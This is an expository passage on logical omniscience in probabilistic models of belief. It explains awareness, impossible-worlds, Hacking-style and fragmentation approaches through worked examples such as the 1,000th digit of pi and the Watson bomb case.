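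Sometimes evidence hardly changes the committee's degrees of belief. Suppose Alice draws a ball a hundred times, replacing it each time, and every draw is yellow. Each member was already certain of the number of yellow balls, so only the member who thought there were none drops out. The committee's degrees of belief that the next ball will be yellow still range from 1/120 to 1/2. Bradley, who defends sets of probabilities, describes this "belief inertia" as a major alleged problem for them. The modeller can avoid the inertia here by choosing members who are unsure about the number of yellow balls and whose starting opinions are not too extreme. But then the choice of members needs a justification, just as the choice of a single weight function did.

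## Why agents in these models believe every logical truth

The members of Alice's committee disagreed about the urn, but all of them were certain that the ball would be either yellow or not yellow, and any added member would have been certain of it too. In every weighted model so far, the agent is certain of every logical truth, however complicated. This is part of logical omniscience, the property of believing every logical truth and every consequence of one's beliefs.

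### From the truth clause to omniscience

Logical omniscience follows from the truth clause, on which an agent believes whatever is true at every accessible world. A logical truth is true at every world, so the agent believes it. Anything that follows from the agent's beliefs is also true at every accessible world, so the agent believes that too. Dropping a condition on accessibility, such as transitivity, doesn't change this. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) also distinguish weaker forms of omniscience, such as believing "p and q" whenever one believes p and believes q. Neighbourhood models, which list the believed propositions directly, can avoid every form except closure under logical equivalence. Logically equivalent sentences express the same proposition, so an agent who believes one also believes the other.

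Logical omniscience does little harm in the yard example, where Zoe can easily survey four worlds. It matters when something takes a long time to work out. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella 2007) points out that computer security researchers often want to reason about an attacker who cannot factor a large number. In the standard model, an attacker who knows the number also knows its factors.

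### A digit of pi

Models with weighted worlds have the same problem, because their degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability. Every logical truth has degree 1, logically equivalent sentences have the same degree, and a consequence never has a lower degree than a claim that entails it.

The 1,000th digit of pi after the decimal point is 9. This follows from the definition of pi and the laws of arithmetic, so it is true at every world where those laws hold. Before Zoe computes the digit, she would be sensible to believe to degree 1/10 that it is 9. But every weight function on these worlds gives this claim degree 1.

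Following the model also leads to bad decisions. Suppose someone offers Zoe $10 for naming the digit correctly. If she is already certain that it is 9, computing it first is a waste of effort. Elga and Rayo (2021) give an example with higher stakes in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless John Watson solves a difficult logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. According to standard decision theory, Watson should not make even the slight effort to look, because he is already certain of the answer.

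### An ideal reasoner

One reply is that the model describes an ideal reasoner, or what an agent's beliefs commit her to, whether or not she has worked it out. Levesque similarly distinguished explicit beliefs, which an agent holds, from implicit beliefs, which follow from the explicit ones. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) extended this distinction to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs.

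On this reading, the formula for degrees of belief can stay as it is. A degree of 1 for "the digit is 9" is the degree Zoe would have if she had drawn every conclusion available to her. This is a reasonable way to describe the information someone has, but it doesn't help them decide what to do. Zoe's commitment to the digit being 9 doesn't enable her to name it. Similarly, Elga and Rayo say that even if only a logically omniscient agent could be fully rational, it is in a sense reasonable for someone with Watson's abilities to look at the note.

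### Awareness

Fagin and Halpern also proposed a logic in which each world has a list of the sentences an agent is aware of there. She explicitly believes a sentence if it is true at every accessible world and is also on the list. If "the digit is 9" is not on Zoe's list, she does not explicitly believe it.

The list can also represent someone who has never thought of a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that standard epistemic logic leaves this out, because it assumes that the basic claims in the model are all the ones there are for the agent. Economists usually remove from the list every sentence that contains a basic claim the agent is unaware of. If Zoe had never thought about dogs, her list would contain no sentences about dogs.

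But awareness does not change the weights. Halpern and Pucella prove that all the usual axioms of probability still hold in models with awareness, so "the digit is 9" still has degree 1. A modeller could assign degrees only to sentences on the list, but then "the digit is 9" would have no degree, when the sensible degree is 1/10.

Awareness can also give the wrong explanation of an agent's ignorance. In another of Halpern and Pucella's examples, Alice does not know whether a certain number is prime. If it is prime, an awareness model can represent this with a single world, where the number is prime but Alice is not aware of the sentence "the number is prime". In this model she cannot tell that the number is prime, but she does not consider it possible that it isn't.

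Awareness works better with weights when the uncertainty is about someone else. Suppose Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. Eve is aware of its content in some worlds and not in others, and the weights determine how strongly Alice believes Eve has succeeded. Alice does not need to know what method Eve uses. If she does know, Halpern and Pucella suggest modelling the method as an algorithm, so that Eve knows whatever the algorithm returns "yes" for. For example, the algorithm might open an encrypted message only if Eve has the key.

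### Impossible worlds

Another approach also gives weight to impossible worlds. Suppose Zoe has ten accessible worlds, one for each value of the digit, and each has weight 1. Nine of them are impossible, but she cannot tell which nine. Her degree of belief that the digit is 9 is therefore 1/10. If she guesses, her expected winnings from the $10 prize are $1, so computing the digit first is worth up to $9 of effort. The same reasoning explains why Watson should look at the note.

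In Halpern and Pucella's version, each impossible world comes with a list of the sentences that are true there. The list does not have to obey any logical laws, so it can contain both a sentence and its negation, or neither. A possible world where the digit is 9 might have weight 3, for example, and an impossible world might have weight 1.

| True at the impossible world | Degree of "the digit is 9" | Degree of "the digit is not 9" | Sum |
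|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 4/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Neither sentence | 3/4 | 0/4 | 3/4 |

The weights of the worlds still add up in the usual way, but the degrees of a sentence and its negation no longer have to sum to 1. Halpern and Pucella prove that the only constraint on degrees that holds in all such models is that they lie between 0 and 1.

The awareness and impossible-worlds approaches differ greatly once a model includes probabilities, but without probabilities they can represent the same states of knowledge. For any finite list of sentences and any consistent description of the facts, each approach has a model where the facts are as described and the agent knows exactly the sentences on the list. The same is true of the algorithmic approach and of the simplest approach, which just lists what the agent knows.

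The proof for awareness uses an agent with no accessible worlds. Every sentence is then trivially true at all her accessible worlds, so her awareness alone determines what she knows. The proof for impossible worlds uses an agent with one accessible world, an impossible one where exactly the sentences on the list are true. An agent with degrees of belief must have at least one accessible world, because the total weight must be positive. This rules out the construction for awareness but not the one for impossible worlds, since the impossible world can have all the weight.

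Even without weights, the awareness and impossible-worlds approaches give different results if at least one accessible world has to be possible. The agent then cannot believe both p and not-p on either approach, because no possible world makes both true. But the awareness approach allows her to believe that she believes p without believing p, if p is missing from her list at the actual world. The impossible-worlds approach rules this out. If she believes that she believes p, then "she believes p" is true at an accessible world that is possible, so p is true at all her accessible worlds and she believes p.

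The freedom that impossible worlds provide is also their main drawback. For example, an agent can find "it is sunny and windy" more likely than "it is sunny", which Elga and Rayo regard as irrational for anyone who understands "and". The modeller therefore has to decide which impossible worlds to include.

Halpern and Pucella suggest starting with a rough description of the situation and removing only the worlds that fail some simple test. If Alice cares whether each of k numbers is prime, there are 2ᵏ worlds, one for each combination of answers. A simple test might determine that 3 is prime but not whether 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is. As Alice computes more, she can remove more worlds.

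Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, doubts that impossible worlds describe such mistakes correctly. Suppose a chess player makes a move without seeing that it allows checkmate in two. On the impossible-worlds account, the player gave weight to an impossible world where the move was safe. Perhaps the opponent's bishop cannot reach the crucial square in that world, or perhaps it gets there without creating a threat. Neither is plausible, because the player knew how the bishop moves and what it would threaten. The objection seems less serious for the digit of pi, where Zoe has no idea which digit to expect and can easily consider all ten.

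### Implications the agent has not noticed

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed weakening the axioms of probability to allow for limited reasoners. On this approach, a world counts as possible for an agent until she has ruled it out by observation or reasoning. Her degrees of belief need to be consistent only with the logical relations she has recognised.

Suppose Zoe is thinking about a particular 50-digit number and has not noticed that every number divisible by 9 is also divisible by 3. All four combinations are then open to her:

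| Divisible by 9? | Divisible by 3? | Weight before she notices | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | 3 | 0 |
| no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| no | no | 5 | 5 |

At first, she believes to degree 4/10 that the number is divisible by 9 and to degree 2/10 that it is divisible by 3. Once she notices that divisibility by 9 implies divisibility by 3, she rules out the combination "divisible by 9 but not by 3" and renormalises, as if she had learned an ordinary fact. Her degree of belief is then 1/7 for divisibility by 9 and 2/7 for divisibility by 3, which is consistent with the implication.

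A well-known argument for the axioms of probability is that anyone who violates them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. With her original degrees, Zoe would pay 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the number is divisible by 9, and would sell for 20 cents a ticket worth $1 if it is divisible by 3. Together they lose her at least 20 cents in the three combinations that are really possible. But they gain her 80 cents if the number is divisible by 9 and not by 3, a combination she has not yet ruled out. Hacking observed that the argument establishes the usual axioms only if we ignore such combinations. The two bets are fair from Zoe's point of view, and she needs to reason further to see that they are not.

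The weakness of this approach is that it does not specify which implications an agent *should* have noticed. If she has done no reasoning, it allows almost any degrees of belief. Elga and Rayo show that the natural remedy, requiring her to respect all obvious implications and excusing her from the rest, is impossible with a single set of degrees. Suppose that A₁ obviously implies A₂, A₂ obviously implies A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. If her degrees respect every step, her degree of belief in each statement is at most her degree of belief in the next. Her degree of belief in A₁ is therefore at most her degree of belief in Aₙ, so she also respects the implication from A₁ to Aₙ. That implication may not be obvious, since many proofs and calculations reach surprising results through obvious steps.

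### A divided mind

The argument about chains fails if the agent has several sets of degrees of belief and uses them for different purposes. David Lewis and Stalnaker pioneered this idea, known as fragmentation. On their view, someone can have access to information for one purpose but not for another.

Fagin and Halpern, in *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning*, developed a version without degrees. It gives the agent several sets of worlds, called frames of mind, and she believes whatever is true at every world in at least one of these sets. She can believe p in one frame of mind and not-p in another. As with threshold belief, she can believe two things without believing their conjunction. She cannot believe "p and not-p", because it is not true at any world.

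Elga and Rayo's version gives the agent a separate probability function for each type of situation in which she has to choose. Their example is a crossword clue that asks for a six-letter word ending in MT. Two people know how to spell "dreamt", but only one thinks of it. The other will still say yes if someone asks her whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in MT. Her function for this question gives a high probability to "dreamt" being a word with that spelling, while her function for the crossword gives it a low probability. In each situation, she should choose the option with the highest expected value according to that situation's function.

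Elga and Rayo also require that obvious logical information become available to an agent as her attention shifts. She can then follow each step of a long proof as she attends to it, although no single probability function has to conform to all the steps. She can also use expected value to decide what to think about next.

Each of these functions is still an ordinary probability function on possible worlds, so each gives every logical truth probability 1. The functions can differ on the spelling of "dreamt", because English could have had a different spelling, but not on the digit of pi, which is the same in every possible world.

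One way to deal with mathematics is to treat Zoe's ignorance as ignorance about language. She does not know which digit the phrase "the 1,000th digit of pi" refers to. The phrase could have had a different meaning, so there are possible worlds where it refers to 4. Ten possible worlds with equal weight, one for each digit the phrase could refer to, give the right degree of belief, 1/10, without any impossible worlds.

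But Zoe also knows what "pi", "digit" and "1,000th" mean and how to combine them. Together with the laws of arithmetic, these facts leave only worlds where the phrase refers to 9, so the model again makes her certain of the answer. In *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, Soysal regards this as the most pressing problem for the linguistic reply, and defends the reply by adding a computational model of knowledge and belief. A modeller could also keep the facts about meaning in separate fragments, so that Zoe doesn't use them all at once.

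Schwarz thinks the linguistic reply explains some cases, such as that of someone who doesn't know what "dodecahedron" means and so seems not to know that a dodecahedron has 12 faces. It does not explain the chess player's mistake, which has nothing to do with words. The player has all the necessary information but has not put it together.

Fragmentation fits this description better than impossible worlds do, but Schwarz considers it too crude. People can often combine two or three facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight, and Schwarz knows of no fragmentation model that explains this. People may also fail to retrieve a fact because it is stored in the wrong format or their memory is poorly indexed. Schwarz would like a model that allows for such failures without specifying in detail how the agent's mind works, but is not sure that one exists.
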